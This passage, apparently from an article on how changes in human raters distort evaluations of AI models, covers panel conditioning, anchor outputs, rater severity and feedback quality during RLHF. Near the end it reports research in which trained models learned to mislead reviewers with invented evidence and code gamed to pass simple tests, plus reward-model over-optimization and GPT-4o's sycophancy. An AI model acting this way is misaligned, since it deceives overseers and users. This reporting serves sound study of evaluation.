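Survival matching does best in the last row only because its two errors happen to cancel. Weighting by a recorded characteristic could not replace these methods because it couldn't correct for unrecorded traits. Its average errors in the same four situations ranged from −0.12 to −0.31.

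### When the methods disagree

In the running example, the entry-wave correction gives 0.2 points of conditioning and survival matching gives 0.25. Both give a genuine change of 0.1 for the whole panel, because that figure comes from the fresh raters' average, but they divide it differently between stayers and leavers. The entry-wave correction assumes that each group would have risen by 0.1 points without conditioning. Survival matching implies that the stayers would have risen by only 0.05, from 5.3 to 5.35. The leavers would then have had to rise by about 0.18, from 4.55 to 4.73, for the whole panel to reach 5.1.

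If we ignore sampling error, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Stayers and leavers may have responded differently to the guidelines, or the fresh raters who stayed may have been different kinds of people from the original stayers. In a real panel, the disagreement might also be due to chance. With 500 fresh raters, 60% of whom stay, and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.05, so a disagreement of 0.05 would be unremarkable.

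Conditioning may lie outside the range of 0.2 to 0.25, because both methods can be wrong in the same direction. If good moods raised both estimates of the selection difference by 0.1, for example, 0.2 and 0.25 would both be about 0.1 too low. For the same reason, agreement between the methods isn't strong evidence that either is right. Okubo's test for a difference between the two methods detected a problem in 62% of simulations in which the effect of lasting traits changed over time, but in only 4% of those in which moods affected who left, about as often as it would by chance.

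Comparing survival matching with its symmetric version is a better check for moods, and it detected a problem in 99% of those simulations. The two could also differ because conditioning is stronger among raters who stay longer. A developer can therefore use the comparisons to detect a problem, but needs other evidence to identify it.

### Facts that rating cannot alter

One source of such evidence is a negative control, a fact about raters that rating can't change. For example, the developer could ask everyone, before they first rate, how many books they had at home as a child. If stayers and fresh raters differ on this, conditioning can't be the reason, so the difference must come from attrition, provided that both groups came from the same population.

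Experience with chatbots would be a poor control, even if everyone reports it before rating. People who join a year later will probably have used chatbots more than the original raters had when they joined, so the two groups could differ in experience even if nobody had left.

To estimate conditioning in ratings from a control, the developer also has to assume how strongly attrition affects the ratings compared with the control. Okubo calls this ratio the loading:

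conditioning = gap in ratings − loading × gap in the control

Suppose that stayers are 0.2 standard deviations above fresh raters on the control, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the loading is 1, attrition accounts for 0.2 points of the 0.5-point gap in ratings and conditioning for the other 0.3. Conditioning accounts for 0.4 points if the loading is 0.5, and 0.2 points if it is 1.5. The stayers' ratings in wave 1 were 0.3 points above the panel's, so the developer could estimate the loading as 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. But this gives the same result as the entry-wave correction and relies on the same assumption.

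A small gap in the control doesn't prove that attrition had little effect on ratings, because raters who leave because they dislike a model's new style may have owned as many books as everyone else. Using several controls helps, since one whose gap is very different from the others may be faulty. Controls related to how people rate are preferable.

### A Japanese panel

Okubo applied these methods to the Japanese Life Course Panel Surveys, which recruited people in 2007, 2011 and 2019. In the 2011 survey, 2,797 people who had taken part every year since 2007 answered alongside 963 newcomers of similar age. Of the newcomers, 574 took part in the next four waves and 540 in the next five, which made both kinds of survival matching possible. Comparable first-wave answers existed for 268 measures, each a question or one option within a question.

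| Method | Measures with a detected difference (of 268) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 18 |
| Survival matching | 16 |
| Symmetric survival matching | 9 |
| Entry-wave correction | 29 |
| Entry-wave correction, adjusted for sex, birth year and education | 22 |

The threshold was meant to keep false alarms to about a tenth of the findings, but Okubo treats the counts as exploratory. Symmetric matching may have found fewer differences because it used fewer people. Only three measures, including people's view of their own social position, showed a difference under every method. The entry-wave correction and survival matching gave significantly different results for 39 of the 268 measures (14.6%), compared with about 5% expected by chance, so at least one of the assumptions probably fails for some questions.

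The choice of method can change a conclusion. After the entry-wave correction, experienced members were 4.9 percentage points more likely than newcomers to have a job. Survival matching also showed a difference in employment. But the difference was not significant without a correction, or when Okubo adjusted the entry-wave correction for sex, birth year and education.

Results on the use of rating scales were more consistent. Under all five methods, experienced members chose the ends of the scale less often than newcomers, by 0.22 to 0.31 standard deviations, and the midpoint more often, by 0.19 to 0.21. Conditioning could explain this, and a similar effect in raters of AI outputs would make models look more alike than they are. But interviewers collected the 2007 recruits' questionnaires, while the 2011 recruits returned theirs by post, which could also explain the difference. The three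 corrections address only attrition, so they would not remove an effect of the collection method.

If conditioning is the cause, it also doesn't fit the assumption behind Okubo's exact range. Experienced members still used the ends of the scale, whereas an effect that turned every 5 into a 4 would have left no 5s. So of the people who would have given the same answer without conditioning, only some can have changed it. The exact range doesn't apply to such an effect, but the bounds on the average still do.

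Okubo also tested whether attrition alone could explain the answers, without assuming anything about who left. For 21 of 485 measures, an answer seemed more common among experienced members than attrition alone would allow, given the newcomers' answers. Most of these answers were rare among the newcomers, and newcomers who had skipped the question could account for all 21. The test therefore provides no clear evidence of conditioning, but it can detect only large effects.

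As negative controls, Okubo used 23 facts about people's childhoods, such as whether their home had a piano. Because the 2019 recruits belonged to a younger generation, Okubo compared the people who remained from the 2007 and 2011 groups. On average, the 2007 group was 0.035 standard deviations below the 2011 group (95% interval −0.072 to 0.001). Attrition would probably bias a comparison of their answers by no more than about 0.07 standard deviations with a loading of 1, or 0.11 with a loading of 1.5.

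After allowing for the number of tests, the two groups differed significantly on only one fact, whether the childhood home had a telephone. Small differences in age might explain this, because telephones became more common over time, but the groups may also have answered differently worded questions.

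## Comparing model versions when the raters may have changed

In the running example, the outputs stay the same, so any change in their scores comes from the raters. When a developer tests a new model, the outputs and the raters may both change.

Suppose that at wave 2 the 600 stayers also score a new model's outputs and give them an average of 6.0. The whole panel gave the old model's outputs 5.0 at wave 1, so a dashboard would show a gain of a full point. But the stayers now give the old outputs 5.6:

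6.0 − 5.0 = (5.6 − 5.0) + (6.0 − 5.6) = 0.6 + 0.4

Ratings of the same outputs rose by 0.6 because of genuine change in the raters, conditioning and attrition. Only the remaining 0.4 can come from a difference between the models.

### Old and new outputs in the same wave

A same-wave comparison works because a change in the raters, whatever its cause, affects both averages. If the stayers have become 0.3 points more generous towards everything, both averages are 0.3 points higher and the difference is still 0.4.

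For a fair comparison, the same raters should score both models' answers to the same prompts, under the same guidelines, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each answer. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Response drift across frontier large language models*. They had 47 people each score ten models' answers to 62 questions, 620 answers in all, so a harsh participant lowered every model's average. Differences between participants accounted for 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for differences between models. By "drift" they mean departure from a reference answer, not change over time. The scores were therefore an imperfect measure of quality, because a good answer that differed from the reference could get a low score.

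The comparison also assumes that changes in the raters affect both models equally. Suppose raters have come to expect sources for factual claims, and the old model never gives sources. If this lowers the old model's average from 5.8 to 5.6 and leaves the new model's at 6.0, half of the 0.4-point gain comes from the raters' higher expectations. The gain is real by the raters' current standard, but users may not share that standard.

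Memory can also distort the gap, because the stayers have scored the old outputs before but not the new ones. Suppose a quarter of the stayers repeat their wave-1 scores, which average 5.3, and the rest judge the old outputs afresh and give them an average of 5.7. The old outputs then average 5.6 overall (0.25 × 5.3 + 0.75 × 5.7), and the new model leads by 0.4. If everyone had judged afresh, it would have led by 0.3.

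Fresh raters provide a check because they remember neither set of outputs. They gave the old outputs 5.1. If they give the new ones 5.5, their gap matches the stayers' gap of 0.4, which suggests that experience and attrition have little effect on the comparison. If they give the new ones 5.3, their gap is only 0.2, and the developer shouldn't promise new users the improvement that the stayers reported.

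Raters may also judge an output against the one they have just read. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) developed a statistical model in which each score can depend on the quality of the previous item. Suppose raters score 0.1 points too high after reading an old model's output and 0.1 too low after reading a new model's, whichever model wrote the next output. If the two models' outputs alternate, every new output scores 0.1 too high and every old one 0.1 too low, so the new model's measured advantage is 0.2 points too large. If the order is random, both models' outputs are equally likely to follow an old one, so the effect on the difference between the models cancels on average.

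Random order doesn't help if a few impressive answers change a rater's standard for the rest of the session. To avoid this, the developer could randomly assign half the raters to score only old outputs and the other half only new ones. This needs more raters because the comparison is now between different people.

### Reused anchors and unseen outputs

The old model's outputs in this comparison can be anchors, which the panel has scored before, or outputs that nobody has seen. The developer can have both by generating more outputs than the first wave needs. For example, the old model might answer 400 prompts before wave 1. The panel then scores a random 200 of the answers, and the developer stores the rest.

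| Outputs | Average at wave 2 | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, scored at wave 1 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Old model, stored until wave 2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| New model | 6.0 | – |

Using the stored answers keeps raters' memory of earlier scores from affecting the comparison between models. The stored answers also provide an estimate of how much having scored an output before changes its rating, here 0.1 points. This estimate is imprecise, because if the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the averages of two random sets of 200 answers will typically differ by about 0.08 points by chance. Having the new model answer the stored prompts too makes the comparison between models more precise, because a hard prompt tends to lower both models' scores.

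Unseen outputs can't replace anchors entirely, because without earlier scores they can't show whether a particular rater now judges the same text differently. Anchors become less useful with repetition, since raters may have memorized them after ten waves. The developer can retire a few at each wave and add stored answers, keeping enough of the previous set to link one wave to the next.

Storing the text of a model's answers is safer than planning to run the model again, because the company that serves it may withdraw it or update it without changing its name. Zhang and Esposito could not rule out such updates to the models behind their interviewing agent.

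### Marking old exam answers again

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare pupils from different years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US schoolchildren. Its current scorers re-mark some answers from an earlier assessment, and comparing the two sets of marks shows whether scoring has changed. In 2000, scorers re-marked NAEP science answers that pupils had written in 1996.

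A second scorer also marks between 5% and 25% of the current year's answers, depending on the sample, which gives a baseline for how often scorers agree. If two current scorers agree on 90% of answers but current and earlier scorers agree on only 80%, ordinary disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. NAEP also uses old answers in training, to check that scorers are ready to start. A developer could do the same with old outputs, which would help prevent a change of standard as well as detect one.

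Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that choosing old test papers for rescoring based on their original scores can make both the percentage of exact agreement and the usual t-statistic misleading.

Regression to the mean can explain part of an apparent change in raters when old outputs are rated again. Suppose a developer's old outputs averaged 5.0 on a 7-point scale, and the developer picks equal numbers from each point on the scale to be rated again, so the chosen outputs averaged 4.0 the first time. If the test–retest reliability of an output's score is 0.6, they should average 4.4 the second time (5.0 + 0.6 × (4.0 − 5.0)). The raters will seem to have become 0.4 points more lenient even if they haven't changed. Weighting the chosen outputs to match the original mix of scores removes this bias, but the usual significance tests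 may still be unreliable.

Changes in exam scoring can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes moved pupils' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. But Measurement Inc. is a scoring company describing its own research, and exam scorers may work under tighter control than people who rate AI outputs.

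### Linking batches through shared raters

Sometimes a developer has already collected scores for several versions without anchors. The scores are still comparable if some raters scored more than one version. Suppose rater A scored versions 1 and 2, and rater B scored versions 2 and 3:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5.0 | 5.4 | – |
| Rater B | – | 4.6 | 4.9 |
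| Raw average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

A scored version 2 higher than version 1 by 0.4 points, and B scored version 3 higher than version 2 by 0.3, although the raw averages suggest that the model has stayed the same or got slightly worse. Both raters scored version 2, and B's score was 0.8 points lower than A's. On A's scale, B's 4.9 for version 3 would therefore be 5.7, a gain of 0.7 over version 1.

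Zhang and Esposito use a model of this kind for their interviewing agent:

score = quality of the agent in that batch − severity of the reviewer + noise

To separate the first two terms, the developer needs shared raters who link all the versions, either directly or through other versions. If A had scored only version 1 and B only versions 2 and 3, no rater would link version 1 to the others. Within a batch, the difficulty of an item also mustn't affect who scores it. If B always got the hardest interviews, he would look harsher than he is.

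Severity has to stay constant too. If both raters in the table became 0.2 points more lenient with each new version, the true gains would be 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3 instead of 0.7. The raters would still be 0.8 points apart on version 2, so nothing in the table would reveal the error. Overlap can reveal a rater whose severity changes relative to the others', but not a drift that all raters share, which looks the same as a change in the model.

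In Zhang and Esposito's 14 batches, three reviewers checked nine aspects of each recording, such as delays, audio quality and conversation structure, and the researchers combined these into an index. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in the index. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

| Estimate | Trend in the index (standard deviations a month) |
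|---|---|
| Raw scores | +0.002 |
| Adjusted for reviewers | +0.102 |
| Original reviewer only | +0.124 |

The raw trend is almost flat because the stricter reviewer's arrival in May hid the improvement.

A single correction for severity would not have been enough. The new reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than his colleague about delays, but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation. He was more lenient about critical failures, reporting them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with her 5.0%. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on events, such as whether the video froze.

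The researchers tested whether severity was constant by measuring the gap between the two reviewers in each of the nine batches they shared. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which varies more than chance would normally produce (p = 0.015). It showed no steady trend, so the adjustment is probably good enough for measuring changes over several months, though not for judging a single batch.

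This test can't detect drift that the reviewers share, and the timing gives some reason to worry about it. The largest step in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. No logged update to the agent explains it, but the second reviewer had just joined. If the two discussed their work and both became more lenient, the result would look the same. Zhang and Esposito suggest other explanations, including a delayed effect of an April update, an unrecorded change to the agent and a different mix of interviews.

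Between May and September, support tickets from job candidates about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This is some independent evidence that the agent improved, though the kinds of people applying also changed over the summer. The reviewers could have tested for a shared drift directly by scoring some of the March recordings again in August.

### Many-facet Rasch models

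Subtracting a rater's severity from every score assumes that a point represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale. This assumption fails near the top, where a lenient rater who already gives an old answer 7 out of 7 can't score a better one higher. Many-facet Rasch models, which Linacre introduced in 1989, avoid this problem by modeling the odds of each score, and they estimate output quality and rater severity together.

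*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to people's ratings of summaries on several criteria, and separately to ratings by language models. For each step up the scale:

log odds of the higher score over the lower = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold

Quality is a property of the summary, and severity is a property of the rater. A criterion is difficult if high scores on it are rare even after accounting for the other terms. Each threshold measures how hard it is to move from one score to the next.

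Suppose a new output is one unit better than an old one, and raters are choosing between a 6 and a 7. A strict rater gives the old output a 7 in 50% of cases and the new one a 7 in 73%. For a rater who is two units more lenient, those figures are 88% and 95%. The same one-unit difference in quality produces a gap of 23 percentage points for the strict rater and only 7 for the lenient one. The raw gap between two unchanged models can therefore shrink if a panel becomes more lenient.

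Analysts can't detect a shared drift with the model alone. If every output's quality and every rater's severity fall by 0.3, the model's predictions stay the same, so analysts have to fix part of the scale by assumption. For example, *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* assumes that the difficulties of the essay tasks average zero and that the writers' ability follows a normal distribution.

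An exam board that distributes essays at random over several days can reasonably assume that their average quality is the same each day. A developer comparing model versions can't safely assume the same about outputs from different waves, because that would rule out an improvement in advance, and the analysis would attribute any gain to more lenient raters. A better solution is to use anchor outputs, whose quality the developer holds fixed in the statistical model, so that a general rise in their scores counts as a change in the raters.

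The standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that each rater's severity is constant. Some extensions estimate a separate severity for each period, but Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that treating the periods as unrelated wastes information, because a rater who was strict last week will probably be strict this week. Uto's model links each period's severity to the one before, which should help most when a rater has scored few outputs in a period. It still needs anchors or another fixed point to distinguish drift shared by the raters from a change in output quality.

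The standard version also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi and colleagues relax this assumption and allow raters to become better or worse at distinguishing good work from bad over a sequence. This could affect same-wave comparisons too. If practice makes raters more discerning, the rating gap between two unchanged models could grow from, say, 0.3 to 0.4 points.

Language models that act as judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), many such models scored the same essays, and their severity spanned 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of a judge as a separate rater. A developer who upgrades the judge and the model it evaluates at the same time should therefore have the old and new judges score some of the same outputs.

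### Tenure, calendar time and hiring cohort

Many rating projects keep hiring, so their raters differ in tenure and in when they joined. A hiring cohort is the group of raters who joined at the same wave. Later cohorts may differ from earlier ones, for example because the developer started recruiting through another platform.

Suppose that one cohort joins at each of three waves and everyone scores the same anchor outputs. Every cohort averages 5.0 at every wave. The obvious conclusion is that nothing has changed, but the same averages would appear if three effects were cancelling out. Each additional wave of tenure might raise scores by 0.1, each later cohort might score 0.1 higher than the one before, and each calendar wave might lower everyone's scores by 0.1. The table adds up the effects of tenure, cohort and calendar time, in that order:

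| Joined at | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Wave 2 | – | 0 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Wave 3 | – | – | 0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

The effects cancel because a rater's tenure is always the current wave minus the wave in which she joined, plus one. They would also cancel with any other number in place of 0.1, and hiring more raters wouldn't help.

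If the raters score a new version of the model at each wave instead of the same anchors, the calendar effect includes the change in the model. The table would then be consistent with a model that loses 0.1 points with every version, while the raters' growing experience and more generous recruits hide the decline.

Okubo proves the general result in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, for panels without attrition in which the three effects add together. Analysts can't measure a conditioning effect that adds the same amount each time, but they can detect a change in that amount. Between waves 2 and 3, the first cohort goes from its second wave of rating to its third, and the second cohort from its first to its second. Calendar time affects both equally, and each cohort is compared with itself. If the first cohort's scores rise by 0.2 points less, the conditioning effect must be slowing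 down. If both rise equally, conditioning may be absent or may be adding the same amount each time.

If the hiring cohorts in this example were comparable, newcomers' scores could differ between waves only because of calendar time. Newcomers average 5.0 at every wave, so there would be no calendar effect. Experienced raters score the same as newcomers within each wave, so there would be no conditioning either.

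If the developer isn't sure that the cohorts are comparable, they can still bound the effect of conditioning by assuming a limit on how much the cohorts differ. If each cohort's average differs from the previous one's by at most 0.05 points, conditioning could add or subtract at most 0.05 per wave, so by a rater's fifth wave its effect would be between −0.2 and +0.2. The developer could also assume that conditioning stops after a certain number of waves. That would give a single estimate, but the developer couldn't confirm that assumption from the scores, because an effect that keeps growing steadily would fit them equally well.

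The hiring schedule affects how much the developer can learn. If new raters join only every fourth wave, everyone working at wave 6 is in their second or sixth wave of tenure. Any pattern that repeats every four waves of tenure will look like a calendar effect. Even with comparable cohorts, the developer could measure conditioning only at the fifth, ninth and thirteenth waves of tenure, and so on.

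Breaks can make conditioning easier to detect. Suppose a new cohort joins every month, and each rater works for two months, rests for two and works for two more. If each round of rating raises scores by 0.1, they will rise by 0.1 between the first and second rounds, one month apart, and also between the second and third, three months apart. No combination of steady calendar and cohort trends would produce that pattern, so with enough cohorts the developer could detect this effect. An effect that grows by the same amount every month would still go undetected.

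### What fixed-effects regressions absorb

Analysts often deal with differences between raters and waves by using two-way fixed effects, which means giving each rater and each wave its own constant in a regression. These constants absorb a steady conditioning effect. If every extra wave of tenure adds 0.1 points, the effect on a rater is:

0.1 × current wave − 0.1 × wave she joined

The first part is the same for everyone in a wave, and the second never changes for a given rater. So if the developer gives some raters a checklist earlier than others, steady conditioning won't bias the estimate of the checklist's effect. Okubo shows that this holds for every part of the conditioning effect that the data can't identify. If all the raters joined in the same wave, the constants absorb conditioning of any shape, because everyone has the same tenure at each wave.

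However, if all raters move from the old model to the new one at wave 3, the constant for that wave absorbs the new model's effect along with anything else that affected scores at wave 3. The regression can compare the two models only if both receive ratings in the same wave.

Even then, conditioning can cause errors if it isn't steady. Suppose scores jump by 0.3 points at a rater's second wave and then level off. If the developer gives the new model mostly to newcomers, that model will tend to look worse than it is. Okubo corrects for this by adding a separate regression term for each length of tenure. This works if raters with the same tenure score different models, but not if tenure alone determines which model a rater scores.

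### A false trend before the new model arrives

That last arrangement can easily occur. Suppose new raters join at every wave, score the old model's outputs for four waves and then switch to the new model's. To estimate the effect of the switch, the developer fits a regression with a constant for each rater and each wave, and plots the estimated effect for each wave before and after the switch. Analysts call this an event study.

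The constants absorb any steady trend, so the developer has to choose two waves as reference points and set the effect at both to zero. Suppose these are a rater's third and fourth waves. Suppose also that the two models are equally good, and that conditioning raises scores quickly at first and then levels off:

| Rater's wave | Model | Conditioning | Apparent effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
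| 1 | Old | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | Old | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Old | 0.30 | 0 (reference) |
| 4 | Old | 0.35 | 0 (reference) |
| 5 | New | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 6 | New | 0.35 | −0.10 |

Conditioning rises by 0.05 between the two reference waves. The regression extends a straight line through those waves in both directions and estimates the effect at each wave as the deviation from that line. At wave 6 the line is at 0.45 but conditioning is still 0.35, so the apparent effect is −0.10. The developer sees scores improving before the new model arrives and getting worse afterwards, though neither model is better.

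When analysts see a trend before an intervention, they usually suspect that people anticipated the intervention or that the comparison groups were already diverging. Okubo shows that conditioning can produce such a trend when neither has happened. Correcting for tenure doesn't work in this design because every rater's fifth wave is her first with the new model. The developer would need to estimate conditioning from another group of raters.

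Without one, the developer can still limit the possible error by assuming a maximum change, from one wave to the next, in the amount the conditioning effect adds. If that maximum is 0.05 points, the error is at most 0.05 points one wave beyond the nearest reference wave, 0.15 two waves beyond and 0.30 three waves beyond, so long-term effects are the least certain.

It is better to design the study to avoid this problem. The developer could randomize when each rater moves to the new model, so that raters with the same tenure score different models, and include tenure in the regression. Or every rater could score some outputs from both models at every wave, so that the developer could compare the models directly.

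## Tracking the quality of feedback through training updates

Developers who train on human feedback usually work in rounds, collecting new choices after each update. They track measures of feedback quality from round to round because worse feedback can make the model worse. Like average scores, these measures can change when the raters haven't, or stay the same when the raters have changed.

### Four measures of quality

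Agreement with reference answers is the most direct measure. Experts decide the right answers for some items in advance, and the developer counts how often raters give them. But researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that unrepresentative reference answers will systematically miss problems. If every reference item is a factual question, for example, a high score is weak evidence of how well raters judge tone. A reference answer can also be wrong, in which case raters who notice the error score lower.

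Measuring agreement between raters doesn't require reference answers, but it can't detect mistakes that all the raters make. Most of the researchers who managed annotation in Harvey's study aimed for high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, even though they knew it didn't guarantee correct labels. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because raters may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the answer may depend on the rater's values. Harvey's team cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay many of the annotators, although widespread disagreement is more likely to come from a problem with the task.

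A rater can be self-consistent and still be wrong, because self-consistency only shows whether she repeats her own judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so developers can't easily predict who will be inconsistent and have to measure it by repeating items.

The fourth measure is how often a reward model trained on earlier choices predicts later ones. A low score may mean that the raters have changed, that the outputs have changed or that the reward model is poor. A high score doesn't show that the choices are good, because if raters always pick the longer answer, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly from word count alone.

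The choice of test labels can also hide an improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators each judged the same pairs of responses. A reward model matched the label of one randomly chosen annotator 59.0% of the time, both before and after training on pairs with unanimous labels. Its accuracy on unanimous test pairs, however, rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Disagreement among the annotators had hidden this improvement in the first test. But unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, so testing only on them would reveal little about how the model handles close calls.

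### When the comparisons get harder

Suppose raters agree with the reference answer on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. With an early model, 60% of the pairs are easy, because one response is often plainly bad. As the model improves, bad responses become rarer and the easy share drops to 40%. The raters are exactly as good as before, but their overall agreement falls:

- early model: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%
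- later model: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

The other measures fall too. If raters make mistakes independently, two raters agree on 82% of easy pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of hard ones (0.6² + 0.4²), so overall agreement drops from 70% to 64%. Self-consistency drops by the same amount if a rater's mistakes on two occasions are independent. Even a reward model that always picked the reference answer would predict only 72% of the raters' choices, down from 78%.

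To correct for this, the developer calculates agreement separately for easy and hard pairs and combines the two figures using the same weights in every round. Equal weights give 75% for both models, which correctly shows no change.

The correction can also reveal an improvement. Suppose training raises raters' agreement to 92% on easy pairs and 64% on hard ones, while the share of easy pairs falls to 40%. Agreement rises from 75% to 78% with a fixed half-and-half mix, but overall agreement falls from 78% to about 75%, so a developer who looked only at the overall figure might cancel training that worked.

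The raters under test shouldn't decide which pairs are hard. If they become careless and call more pairs close, the correction will count their carelessness as difficulty. A separate group of experts could classify a sample from each round instead. Two difficulty categories may also be too few, because the hard pairs can get harder. Anchor outputs keep the mix of pairs constant, but they come from older models, so they can't show how well raters judge the newest model's outputs.

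### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 language models in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. As newer versions of the model became available, Meta used them to produce the responses. Over the batches, the share of near-ties grew and the share of strong preferences shrank. Meta attributed this to annotators finding it harder to choose between two good responses.

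The reward model was much less accurate on close pairs. For helpfulness, it predicted the annotators' choices this often:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

If each of the four preference ratings made up a quarter of the pairs, the reward model's average accuracy would be 66.0%. If the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the strongest preference to the weakest, it would be 61.7%, even with the same reward model and equally good annotators. Annotators also agreed less when the two responses in a pair were similar.

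Meta's explanation is plausible, but the annotators also changed. New ones joined during the project, and existing ones became more familiar with the task. Experienced annotators might have grown reluctant to call anything "significantly better", which would also increase the share of near-ties. To check for this, Meta could have asked annotators to rate some first-week pairs again in the last week. If they rated those pairs as closer than before, better models couldn't be the whole explanation.

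A change in how annotators used these ratings could have affected training, because Meta's reward model learned from how strongly annotators preferred a response as well as which one they preferred. The training objective required a larger gap between the two responses' rewards when the preference was strong. If annotators had started to say "slightly better" where they used to say "significantly better", the reward model would have learned a smaller gap between the same two responses.

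Developers may also make the task harder on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used more complex prompts as Llama 3 improved, to target its remaining weaknesses. When prompts get harder, agreement is likely to fall from one round to the next, and that alone isn't a reason to retrain the raters.

### Testing a reward model on later batches

Nie and colleagues trained reward models on successive batches of choices from late 2024 and tested each model on every batch. These are the results for responses to finished conversations:

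| Trained on batches up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did well on the batches it had trained on and much worse on later ones. In a separate task, where annotators themselves chatted with the character, the September model predicted later choices barely better than chance.

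A sudden change in the annotators probably didn't cause the drop. The September and October batches were less than four weeks apart, and adding later choices to the training data didn't make the reward models worse at predicting September's, as it should have if annotators had reversed their views. New kinds of conversation and response probably explain more of the drop. Some of it could also come from similarities between training and test examples within a batch, which would make scores too high for batches the models were trained on.

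Nie's team attribute the compatibility between batches to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. This is reasonable, but the results don't prove that annotators applied the same standard throughout. Responses from different model versions may look different, so a reward model could learn one rule for September's style and another for December's. Having current annotators judge some of September's pairs again would test this better. The team also changed the guidelines during the project, after one version of the chatbot used too many emojis.

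### Errors that raters find harder to catch

Keeping the mix of difficulty constant won't help if training changes how errors look. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They used small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program.

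For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and one to people's judgements of answers with supporting arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who review code often rely on a few simple tests. Reviewers then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training.

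| Task and source of reward | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In the second row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

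Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both models had got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the last column. Most reviewers (71% to 90%, depending on the experiment) made more errors with the trained model. Reviewers also worked at least as hard, using the full three minutes for questions and slightly more time for programs. The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence, argue more consistently for wrong answers and write tangled programs that still passed the reviewers' own tests.

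Agreement between raters can rise even as this happens, so the problem shows up only when verdicts are checked against the reference answers. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts a wrong answer with the probabilities in the first row. Two reviewers then give the same verdict on a wrong answer 50% of the time before training (0.467² + 0.533²) and 58% of the time afterwards, because both accept it more often.

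The flawed rewards seem to have caused the effect, since a model trained on the correct answers misled people far less often. But the experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, and reviewers had strict time limits, so the size of the effect may be quite different with current models or with reviewers who have better tools.

Reward scores and results diverged in another way in more recent work on Meta's chatbots. The twelfth version scored higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high rate, under a reward model based on conversations with real users, but in only 43.7% under one based on internal testers' conversations. When Meta gave the new version to a random group of users, a measure of how much active users engaged with it fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too heavily for the reward model's scores, and they now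 treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The result doesn't show that the chatbot misled anyone, and engagement is a poor measure of whether answers are true or useful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

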